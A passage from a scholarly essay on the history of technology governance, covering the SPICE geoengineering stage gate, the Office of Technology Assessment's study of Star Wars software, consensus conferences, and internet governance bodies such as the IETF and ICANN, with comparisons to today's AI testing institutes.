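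The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that scenarios can draw attention away from existing problems and toward imagined ones. A writer begins by saying that a technology might become possible, and a few pages later treats it as something society must prepare for. Guston replied that he offered several scenarios and that none were predictions, but this helps only if readers keep it in mind.

Nanotechnology was also an easy test of anticipatory governance, because it entered sunscreens, coatings and electronics without the upheaval its promoters had promised or the revolt officials had feared. Anticipatory governance may have contributed to that outcome, but it could have happened anyway. By 2016 its supporters described their aims modestly. Valdivia and Guston (2016), in *Responsible Innovation*, called for incremental reform that would bring choices about innovation closer to democratic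 principles. They told companies that looking beyond profit could also reduce their liability and regulatory costs.

### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave these ideas their most widely used form in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They described responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Reflexivity includes accepting that others may see the problem differently, and responsiveness means being able to change course based on what one learns.

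They thought the dimensions should work together. A laboratory that consults the public but cannot change its plans is inclusive without being responsive, and its consultation is mostly for show. Their earlier paper, *Responsible research and innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012), emphasised democratic control over the purposes of research as well as its risks. This went well beyond the work of research ethics committees, which normally ask whether a study is safe and lawful and leave its purpose to the scientists.

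The framework grew partly out of a British project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, or SPICE. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth because the particles they release reflect sunlight, and SPICE researchers studied whether people could copy the effect. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the team came from four universities and began work in 2010. They wanted to find suitable particles, model the consequences of releasing them, and test a way to get them into the stratosphere.

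The plan for the test was to pump water through a hose hung from a tethered balloon one kilometre up. A few dozen litres would come out as mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. The data would help engineers model a system 20 kilometres high. The project had passed ethical review, and the physical risk was negligible. But the test would also have been Britain's first field trial of a technology for engineering the climate.

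The research councils that funded SPICE therefore made the test conditional on a stage gate, a point at which a project must meet set criteria to continue. Companies already used stage gates to manage new products. A panel judged SPICE against five criteria. Its members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists (Macnaghten, 2023, *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*).

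| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and its main risks are known, managed and acceptable | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and can review them as new information emerges | Passed, pending further work |
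| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Passed, pending further work |

An ordinary review would have covered only the first two criteria and approved the balloon flight. The other three covered reflexivity, anticipation with responsiveness, and inclusion. In September 2011 the councils postponed the test so that the team could do the work these required, while campaigners demanded that the councils cancel it.

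The project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the test off in May 2012, pointing out that no agreed rules existed for outdoor geoengineering experiments. It had also emerged that people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system, which raised the question of who stood to profit. The modelling and laboratory work went on. *Experiment Earth* (Stilgoe, 2015) tells the full story.

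Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) held discussions with members of the public and found that almost all were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, so it would be wrong to say that the public stopped it. Very few, however, were comfortable with using particles in the stratosphere. In December 2012, Macnaghten ran seven more discussion groups, whose participants doubted that research would stay separate from use. They thought nobody would learn the full effects until somebody used the technology for real, which is a particularly bad form of the Collingridge dilemma.

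Supporters of the test had a reasonable complaint. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called SPICE a vital first step before anyone could consider large-scale geoengineering. If a puff of water vapour cannot pass, opponents may be able to block almost any research by pointing to its distant uses, and governments could later face a climate emergency knowing less than they might have. STS scholars answer that early experiments build expertise, patents and careers, which make later stages harder to refuse. The patent application is some evidence for this, but none of the five criteria covered ownership of the technology, so the gate worked partly because someone noticed a problem it had not been designed to catch.

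The best-known accounts of SPICE also come from people who were close to it. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten worked alongside the project while developing their framework (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). This gave them unusual access, but they were partly evaluating their own experiment. Watson seems to have found the exercise worthwhile, since he and a colleague joined Stilgoe in writing *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013).

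### Two routes into AI governance

Miles Brundage applied responsible innovation directly to AI in a 2016 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation". He used the framework to judge how AI researchers had dealt with the social effects of their work, and argued for a more systematic approach. The chapter clearly borrows from responsible innovation, because Brundage had the training, used the concepts and credited them. He took his doctorate at Arizona State University, where Guston taught. After the chapter was published, he joined the Oxford institute where Dafoe's group was based, and later worked on policy at OpenAI.

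Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he began his doctorate in a leading STS department, at Cornell University, because he wanted to explain large patterns in the history of technology, such as the steady improvement of computer chips and the tendency of simple societies to come before complex ones. His teachers told him that this was technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly, and that no serious scholar held it.

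He answered them in a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, an STS journal, arguing that both sides could be right at different scales. Historians who study meetings and workshops see people making choices, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody chose. In the interview he compared the determinist to someone who notices that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. Scientists who study wind and thrown stones can fairly ask how the Moon moves the water, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody can explain it yet.

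Dafoe's own explanation for the pattern is "military–economic competition". A group can adopt or refuse a technology as it likes, but it needs resources to maintain its way of life and has to survive its neighbours. If one group adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy it or lose ground. Historians of technology like to say that a new technology opens a door without forcing anyone through, and Dafoe replied that this competition forces groups through it.

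His main example is Japan. After about 1600 the Tokugawa rulers brought gun-making under central control and largely closed the country to foreigners. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. Fifteen years later Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's claim that the Japanese had forgotten how to make firearms goes too far, since peasants kept many guns for scaring animals off their crops. Still, Japanese weapons had fallen far behind, and Japan could ignore this only until a stronger power chose to intervene.

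Dafoe still recommends the interview on his website as an overview of his perspective, next to his 2018 agenda. He evidently took the question of who controls technology from STS, and his answer led to much of his interest in races between great powers. STS therefore influenced AI governance partly through Dafoe, who had studied it and disagreed with it.

The argument also made Dafoe cautious about steering. Many people in AI safety favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea underlies the whole field of AI safety but is hard to carry out. The person steering has to find two viable paths, foresee where each leads, and move people onto the better one when others are not already taking it. Collingridge thought nobody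 could do the second step reliably.

In 2025 Dafoe led a team at Google DeepMind that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped produce the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Testing a model before taking the next step resembles a stage gate. But a public funder ran the SPICE gate and could withhold money, and its panel asked about the purpose of the research as well as its safety. An AI company that runs its own gate both sets the criteria and funds the next step.

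### Can the public restrain a race?

Dafoe's theory leads to a serious objection to public participation. Citizens in one country might deliberate carefully and decide that AI should develop slowly, but their decision, like Tokugawa Japan's, would last only as long as stronger powers allowed. If a rival country went ahead and gained wealth or military power from AI, the first country would have to follow or accept a weaker position.

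STS scholars can accept much of this and still defend participation. Competition rewards useful functions, but many designs can usually perform them. A state may feel forced to adopt military AI, but no rival forces it to let an algorithm decide who gets welfare payments or to hide how the algorithm works. Rob Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours and doubted that fear of invasion shapes British housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined, though he thought appeals to national security still had great force in domestic politics.

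*The Dangerous Appeal of Tech* (Jasanoff, 2021) uses the history of Bengal's textile industry to criticise determinism and question the idea that competition selects the best technology. Britain ruled Bengal and set the tariffs, but a determinist would explain the outcome only by British machines making cheaper cloth than Bengali weavers could. Dafoe could answer that conquest is the kind of competition he means, and cite Perry's cannon as support. Jasanoff's example is a stronger objection to the inference that the winning technology was better for the people who had to adopt it.

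Another reply is that races depend partly on what people believe. Dotson (2015), who cites Dafoe's article, treats the belief that a technology is unavoidable as itself an obstacle to democratic control. If two governments each race only because they think the other will never stop, changing that belief could slow them both. Schelling had noticed something similar in the informal pause in nuclear testing.

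History gives some support to each side. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, despite warnings that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the lead. Both built one and lost money on it, and the United States suffered no harm. Nuclear testing is a harder case, because the rivalry was military. Public anger about fallout helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. This stopped the superpowers' tests that were poisoning the public, but they moved testing underground and went on developing weapons.

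Public participation therefore seems able to change how countries compete, and sometimes to show that a supposed race is not worth running. It is much less likely to hold back a government that believes a short lead in AI would be decisive. Citizens who want restraint then need their government to reach an agreement with its rivals, and arms control theory offers more guidance on that than STS does.

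### Inevitability and decoys

STS researchers who have recently studied AI are more suspicious of companies than those in the nanotechnology programmes were, and more interested in money. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that much public criticism of AI is aimed at "decoys". A decoy is a subject of debate that looks like a way to hold AI companies to account but draws attention away from how investors and companies are accumulating power. Companies create some decoys deliberately, while others grow out of the work of sincere critics.

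Vertesi and colleagues count inevitability among their five decoys. If everyone assumes human-level AI is coming, a risky investment looks necessary, and a town's objection to a data centre looks like a brief delay. They think the supposed race between the United States and China strengthens this assumption. Promoters of the race like to invoke the Manhattan Project, but they leave out the guilt many of its scientists felt and their later work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

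Politicians who dislike AI companies can make the same assumption. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses an October 2025 video lecture in which the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. The essay relates such warnings to determinism and examines why only some of them lead to action.

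Vertesi and colleagues also criticise participation itself. When a company invites affected communities to help design a system, they may make it less biased, but they also help to build it. They have no say over where the capital goes or whether the system should exist. In Winner's terms, they discuss features after someone else has made the yes-or-no decision. This criticism breaks sharply with the inclusion that Stilgoe and colleagues recommended, but not with their demand for democratic control over purposes.

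They also treat safety as a distraction. In their view, talk of AI destroying humanity makes the companies look best placed to prevent it, while they go on releasing products that harm people now. This criticism applies to much of AI governance, since Dafoe and many of his colleagues started from catastrophic risks. It shows persuasively how companies can benefit from such warnings, but it does not show that the warnings are false.

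The theory of decoys also risks explaining too much. If companies benefit both when critics ignore them and when critics discuss safety, regulation or bias, it is hard to say what effective criticism would look like. Vertesi and colleagues answer that critics should target the financial and political networks behind AI, including the investments that chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers make in one another, which gives researchers something definite to study. Other STS scholars still see uses for the earlier programme. In *Good governance as a response to discontents*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) recommended responsible innovation to AI policymakers, who they thought had made little use of it.

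## Technology assessment: expert advice for legislatures

STS scholars wanted the public to help choose technologies, but in most democracies the public acts mainly through elected legislators. Few of them are scientists, and the experts who brief them often work for the agency or company seeking the legislators' approval. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, was meant to give legislators advisers of their own.

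The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The office produced about 750 assessments and other papers before Congress closed it in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

### How the Office worked

OTA could not choose its subjects freely. Studies could be requested by a committee chair or by OTA's board, which had six members from each party, drawn equally from the House and the Senate. The director could start a study only after consulting the board. The second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own and lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to doing studies that committees requested, as the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* recounts.

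The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and government departments had to supply whatever information OTA asked for. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to assess evidence that others had produced.

For a major study, OTA's staff hired contractors and set up an advisory panel of outside experts with conflicting views. Panel members criticised the work but did not have to endorse the result. The finished report gave Congress several options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. The engineer Jon Peha later defended this practice by pointing out that many members of Congress do not want experts to tell them what to do. Avoiding recommendations also helped OTA serve both parties. Richard Sclove, a critic, replied that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because its staff had to make value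 judgements in framing every study. For example, leaving an option out of a report makes legislators less likely to vote for it.

### Parnas and the software for "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would have to destroy Soviet missiles within their flight time of about half an hour. Computers would track thousands of objects, separate warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. Arms controllers already thought that defending cities against missiles was destabilising, while computer scientists questioned whether anyone could trust the software.

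David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the programme's advisory panel on computing in May 1985, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to military work in general. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

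His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds 10 and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, because small changes in load have small effects. But a program that handles 10 targets and 20 targets may crash at 15, so a successful test is little evidence about the untested cases. Testing every case is impractical. A program whose behaviour depends on only 100 yes-or-no conditions has $2^{100}$ possible combinations, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years.

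Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers could not do this for SDI, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before anyone could fix a fault. They would also have to guess the behavior of Soviet warheads and decoys, which Soviet engineers could change at the last moment.

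Parnas then examined the proposed remedies. He had led a US Navy project, begun in 1977, to rebuild an aircraft's software using the best academic methods. It was supposed to take two to four years but was still unfinished when he wrote. Better methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. He expected little from AI, which at the time often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Programmers added a new rule whenever an old one failed, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict.

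Mathematical proof that a program is correct looked more promising, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, however, an Australian team proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. His other objection, which has held up better, was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

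### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Parnas found allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an early debate among its members about whether to call military computing wrong or unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured technical arguments, which became the group's speciality and gave it authority that an ordinary peace group lacked. But a technical objection, unlike a moral one, lapses once engineers solve the problem.

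CPSR also opposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme begun in 1983 that spent about $1 billion over a decade, much of it on AI. Its planned products included a driverless vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles. In 1984 Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems might act inappropriately in unanticipated situations. They concluded that such systems should not be used for decisions that could have devastating consequences. Many computer scientists, including some at Xerox, supported the programme because it would pay for a generation of research.

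### The defenders' replies

The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, issued its report, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. The remaining members judged that suitable software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years. They agreed with Parnas that conventional methods would fail, and criticised the usual practice of designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards. They preferred a looser design in which groups of weapons would work with little central coordination. Each group would need simpler software, and engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform.

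The benefit of this design depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose a defence has ten groups, each with a one-in-ten chance of software failure during an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing nine or more groups is about one in 110 million. If all ten run the same program and fail together when a Soviet decoy exposes a shared fault, the chance is one in ten. Parnas had already noted that software copes well with partial failure only when the failures are independent and engineers can predict them from experience. Separate teams could write different programs for each group, but the teams would all be working from the same guesses about Soviet weapons.

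John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", also thought the critics were wrong. His files contain a draft statement, *Computing for SDI* (1985), which includes other people's suggestions and which he may never have sent. It says that no law of computer science rules out reliable software on this scale, and that engineers could build simulations harsher than any real attack and prove parts of the program correct. It also cites AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, which was about as long as SDI's might be and worked when the company turned it on, even though nobody had tested it from end to end.

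Later events weakened the telephone comparison. In January 1990, a fault in a software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours. The network had 114 separate switches, but they ran the same program, and failures in some caused others to fail.

Much of the dispute was about how good the defence had to be. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, while the Eastport members did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent, 500 would still arrive, enough to destroy every large American city. But a Soviet general planning to destroy American missile silos could no longer be sure of success, and that doubt might deter him. McCarthy's draft makes the same point.

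However, neither government can be sure that the software will work, so a cautious Soviet planner has to assume that it will and builds more missiles, while a cautious American planner has to assume that it will fail and keeps the missiles the United States already has. In a CPSR debate at MIT, Parnas argued that SDI would weaken the United States' position. Bowyer, in *Video Review*, reports that the AI pioneer Joseph Weizenbaum joined him, while Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen of the Eastport group spoke on the other side.

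### The Office's 1988 report

In the 1986 budget act, Congress ordered its own technology assessment office, OTA, to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack. The legislators who negotiated the act asked specifically about software. Parnas and Seitz sat on the 18-member advisory panel, alongside weapons scientists, defence company executives and independent physicists. SDI's chief scientist attended as an observer.

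The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) largely supported Parnas on the software. OTA saw "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90 per cent of performance, the first time it was used in a real war. OTA noted that large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only through long use and repeated correction. Directly after its own finding, it printed SDI officials' reply that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without a complete test. The reply has some force, but a Minuteman, unlike the SDI system, does not have to coordinate thousands of weapons against an enemy trying to confuse it.

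OTA also applied the logic of arms control, so its advice to legislators combined strategy with software engineering three decades before AI governance had a name. It found that SDI's managers had made no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers had defences in space. Each might then gain by striking the other's satellites first. Schelling had warned of the same instability with missiles. OTA gave Congress five options, from accepting the Pentagon's timetable to returning to the modest research that had preceded SDI.

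The classified version was ready in August 1987, but the Defense Department was slow to clear the public version, which appeared in May 1988. The department withheld the last three chapters, on Soviet countermeasures and the system's survival, though it let OTA print their main conclusions. OTA protested that withholding the chapters stifled public debate and that publishing them would have told the Soviet Union nothing new. Newspapers also simplified the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system would probably fail, whereas OTA had written only that the chance of failure was large enough to take seriously.

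The argument continued after the report. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, again proposed decentralisation as the way to make the software manageable in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. Two years later, Congress's auditors at the GAO found that the design was still changing and warned in *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* that a decision in 1993 to deploy the system would be premature. Nobody ever built the full system, so neither side's prediction was tested.

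In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compared the computing dispute with a parallel one among physicists. The physicists could reach some agreement by appealing to natural laws, such as the limits on how tightly a laser beam can focus. Computer professionals had no comparable laws and remained divided between theory and practice. A legislator who consulted them therefore had to decide which kind of experience to trust.

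### Why Congress closed the Office

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had already made enemies through its work on missile defence. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but accused it of political bias against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), citing a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted".

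Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Closing Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had a budget of about $21 million, set an example. In the debate they argued mainly that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Even its supporters admitted that a study might take 18 months or more and arrive after the vote. Resentment over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) probably made OTA an easier target, but the debate record does not show that it was decisive.

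The claim of duplication looks weak in hindsight. Congress later asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take up technology assessment, and GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, far fewer per year than OTA had. GAO opened a dedicated unit in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Others still wanted a separate office, and the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) sets out a design for one.

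### European parliaments and citizens' panels

European parliaments adapted the model of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the French office, founded in 1983, members of parliament write the assessments themselves. Britain's office, founded in 1989, specialises in briefings of a few pages, which suit the pace of legislation better than OTA's long studies did. The German parliament hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its office.

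From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a subject assessed it in public. They spent two weekends preparing, and chose the questions and the experts. They then questioned the experts for several days, wrote a joint statement and presented it to politicians and the press. The experts could correct factual errors in the statement but could not change its conclusions. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, the Danish parliament largely rejected the practice except for dried spices.

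A panel of 15 cannot represent a country statistically, and the pressure to agree may hide differences among its members. But they can say which risks they consider worth taking, and expertise gives nobody special authority on that. Public involvement did not stop the Danish government from withdrawing the Board's core funding in 2011, and the Board continued as a private foundation.

Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to make assessment part of the design process. Developers meet users, regulators and critics while a product is still being designed. Someone designing a medical sensor, for example, might learn from nurses that its alarms would disrupt a ward, and redesign it before production. This avoids OTA's problem of assessments arriving too late, but assessors who help improve a product may find it harder to say that nobody should build it. Guston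 and Sarewitz's real-time technology assessment took a similar approach in American laboratories.

### AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. That same month, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report's second full edition came out in February 2026.

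| Body | Who sets its work | Independence | Access to developers | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Congressional committees and its board | Board split equally between parties | Board could subpoena; no laboratories | Options only |
| British institute | Ministers | Part of a government department | Voluntary agreements; runs its own tests | Can advise ministers and companies, but cannot stop a release |
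| American institute | Commerce Department | Part of a government department | Voluntary agreements; runs its own tests | Can issue voluntary guidelines, but cannot stop a release |
| International AI Safety Report | Participating governments | Independent writers control the text; government nominees comment | Relies mainly on published evidence | No policy recommendations |

The institutes can run their own tests, which the law forbade OTA to do. This is a large advantage when so much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies that sell it. However, the institutes depend on those companies' consent, and one that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. Formal powers wouldn't remove every such difficulty, since OTA's board could issue subpoenas and the Pentagon still held back three chapters. The European Union has gone further than Britain or the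 United States. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models, with enforcement powers from August 2026, but the Commission acts as a regulator, not as an adviser to a parliament.

The institutes also belong to the executive branch, and Congress created OTA because that branch controlled expertise. Ministers can redirect the institutes without a public vote. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name, Britain to emphasise security and the United States to emphasise standards and innovation. A legislature that wants to check its government's claims about AI needs other advisers.

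The founders of these bodies credited other models. The British government based the taskforce that became its institute on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his inspiration when he proposed an international panel of AI experts in October 2023. The IPCC also avoids recommending policies, so the fact that the AI report does the same is not evidence that its writers copied OTA. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas Bengio's writers have the final say over theirs.

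Suchman's career is better evidence of a connection with the older tradition. She became a prominent STS scholar and later campaigned against autonomous weapons, using arguments similar to those she had made with CPSR in 1984. The similarity between Parnas's argument and present worries about testing AI is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who has to approve a system before seeing it in the conditions that matter most will face the same problem, whether or not they have read him.

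## Internet governance: rules made by companies, engineers, states and civil society together

The internet crossed borders before most legislatures had rules for it, so its engineers had to reach agreement with no common authority above them. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, served one legislature, and each of the new AI institutes answers to one government. Supporters of the way internet governance developed conclude that people can coordinate a global digital system without a treaty or a single authority. They call this approach multistakeholder governance because companies, engineers, civil society and states make the rules together.

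Supporters of this shared governance have their best evidence in the internet's growth. In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), the political scientist Joseph Nye put the number of users at a million in 1992 and nearly three billion in 2014. No world body licensed the networks that joined, and they followed the same technical standards because they benefited from doing so. If one of 1,000 networks that share an address format switches to its own, it loses contact with the other 999, while each of them loses contact with only one. Nobody has to punish the network that left, so a treaty would add little, and governments would need years to amend it each time engineers improved the format.

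This reasoning covers rules that people want to follow once others do, but not rules that someone can profit from breaking. A company that sends junk email, for example, saves money and leaves everyone else to pay for the filters. In 2005 a United Nations panel found that existing organisations were responsible for names, addresses and technical standards, but that it was unclear what kind of global cooperation countries needed on spam and cybercrime.

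### Rough consensus and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let networks exchange data. Anyone may take part and there is no formal membership, so it would be hard to say who should get a vote. In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark gave the IETF its motto, "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how rough consensus is supposed to work.

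A working group discusses a proposal by email and at meetings. The chair may ask supporters and then opponents to hum, to gauge support without counting votes. The chair then asks whether anyone cannot live with the proposal, and why. If the objection is sound, the group changes the design. If most participants think the fix would be worse than the problem, they have to explain why, and the chair can then declare rough consensus despite the objection. The objector can appeal the decision.

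In one of Resnick's examples, an engineer complains that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is elegant. The others agree, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and fear that an untested Y would stop networks from connecting. They have addressed the objection without accepting it. Reasons matter more than numbers, so a hundred people in favour may not amount to rough consensus if five opponents have raised a technical fault that nobody has addressed. "Running code" means that a working program counts for more than a design on paper.

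Resnick wrote partly because IETF groups had drifted towards ordinary voting. Some participants also traded objections, each dropping a valid complaint if the other did the same, which left both faults unfixed. The IETF also cannot make anyone use its standards. Nye points out that companies often decide which standards spread when they choose what to build into their products.

The method works best on questions that engineers can settle by testing, such as whether two AI agents can exchange messages. Testing can't settle whether a model should answer detailed questions about viruses, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the risk.

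### ICANN and the end of American oversight

Domain names need more central control than most standards because two organisations cannot both own the same web address. Someone has to keep the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .br. Computer scientists, chiefly Jon Postel, kept it until the 1990s, when the web became commercial and companies began to fight over names and trademarks.

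The Clinton administration invited the people who ran and used the internet to form a non-profit corporation, because it wanted neither ordinary regulation nor an intergovernmental body in charge. In 1998 they created the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in California. ICANN coordinates domain names and the top level of numerical addresses, but has no general power over what people put online. The US Commerce Department kept oversight through a contract it described as temporary.

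*What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these disputes. He recounts that he and others wanted internet users to elect ICANN's board. ICANN delayed, then held an election for some seats, and several of its critics won. The rest of the board kept them out of decisions and later abolished the elections. ICANN instead offered the public many committees and comment periods, which let people speak but gave them little power to remove anyone.

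Other governments objected that one state supervised a supposedly independent body. A UN summit in 2003 asked for a study, and the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) brought together 40 members from governments, companies and civil society. The group defined internet governance as the work these three sectors do, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and is used. It stressed that this covered far more than names and addresses. It also listed unilateral American control of the master list among the most urgent problems, but its members could not agree on a remedy and proposed four.

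The phrase "in their respective roles" hid a disagreement. The working group's list gave public policy, oversight and treaties to governments, and self-regulation to companies. A government could read the phrase as leaving the important decisions to states, while an engineer could read it as a promise of equal partnership.

Pressure on Washington grew in December 2012, when a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai voted 89 to 55 against the position of the United States and its allies. It grew again in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In March 2014 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that it would give up its role. It ruled out any successor led by governments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* records. A month later Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference where governments,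 companies and civil society queued at separate microphones and took turns to speak.

Internet groups then spent two years writing a plan, which also gave them ways to challenge ICANN's decisions. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents said the United States was handing the internet to Russia and China. The contract still expired, and on 1 October 2016 ICANN (2016) told users that they would notice no difference.

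The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open standards, called the transition a powerful illustration of the multistakeholder model. The transition shows that a multistakeholder body can take over a working system from a government and keep it running, but it is weaker evidence that such a body can arise without a powerful state behind it. American officials proposed ICANN, supervised it for 18 years and set the terms on which they left. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, notes that American agencies also funded the early internet, set its research agenda and defined its protocols, with private firms working inside that framework. Private firms lead the development of AI, however, and no government is in a position to hand control of it to a multistakeholder body.

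### Code as regulation

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. He compared the networks at two universities where he had taught. Anyone could plug in a computer anonymously at Chicago, while people at Harvard had to register their machines first. No law required this difference, and administrators had in effect set a policy on anonymity when they chose how to set up each network.

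Lessig's claim is close to Winner's view that designs can settle political questions, but code is easier to change than a bridge and can control people more precisely. A law against copying a film threatens a penalty afterwards, whereas software can block the copying itself. Lessig worried that companies would regulate this way without the publicity and debate that a law normally gets.

The claim applies readily to AI. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests is regulating its users, who may never see the rule. AI developers have the power that Lessig described, but less control over its effects. A programmer writes the Harvard registration rule directly, while a developer only trains a model towards a rule, which the model may break in situations that nobody tested.

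### Layers

Engineers build networks in layers so that they can change one without redesigning the rest. Email works over a cable or a radio link because the mail program doesn't depend on which one carries the message. In 2000 the law professor Yochai Benkler used the same idea to analyse policy, distinguishing physical infrastructure, the logical layer of software and protocols, and content. The division helps legislators choose where to intervene. Someone who wants to stop a fraudulent website can prosecute its owner, at the content layer, or remove its domain name, at the logical layer. Removing the domain name may also take down innocent pages at the same address.

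In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida borrowed the idea of layering from internet governance and applied it to AI. They credited internet governance as an inspiration and cited a four-layer model of cyberspace by Clark, who wrote the IETF's motto. Both also knew internet governance at first hand, Gasser as head of Harvard's centre for the study of the internet and Almeida as a former chair of NETmundial.

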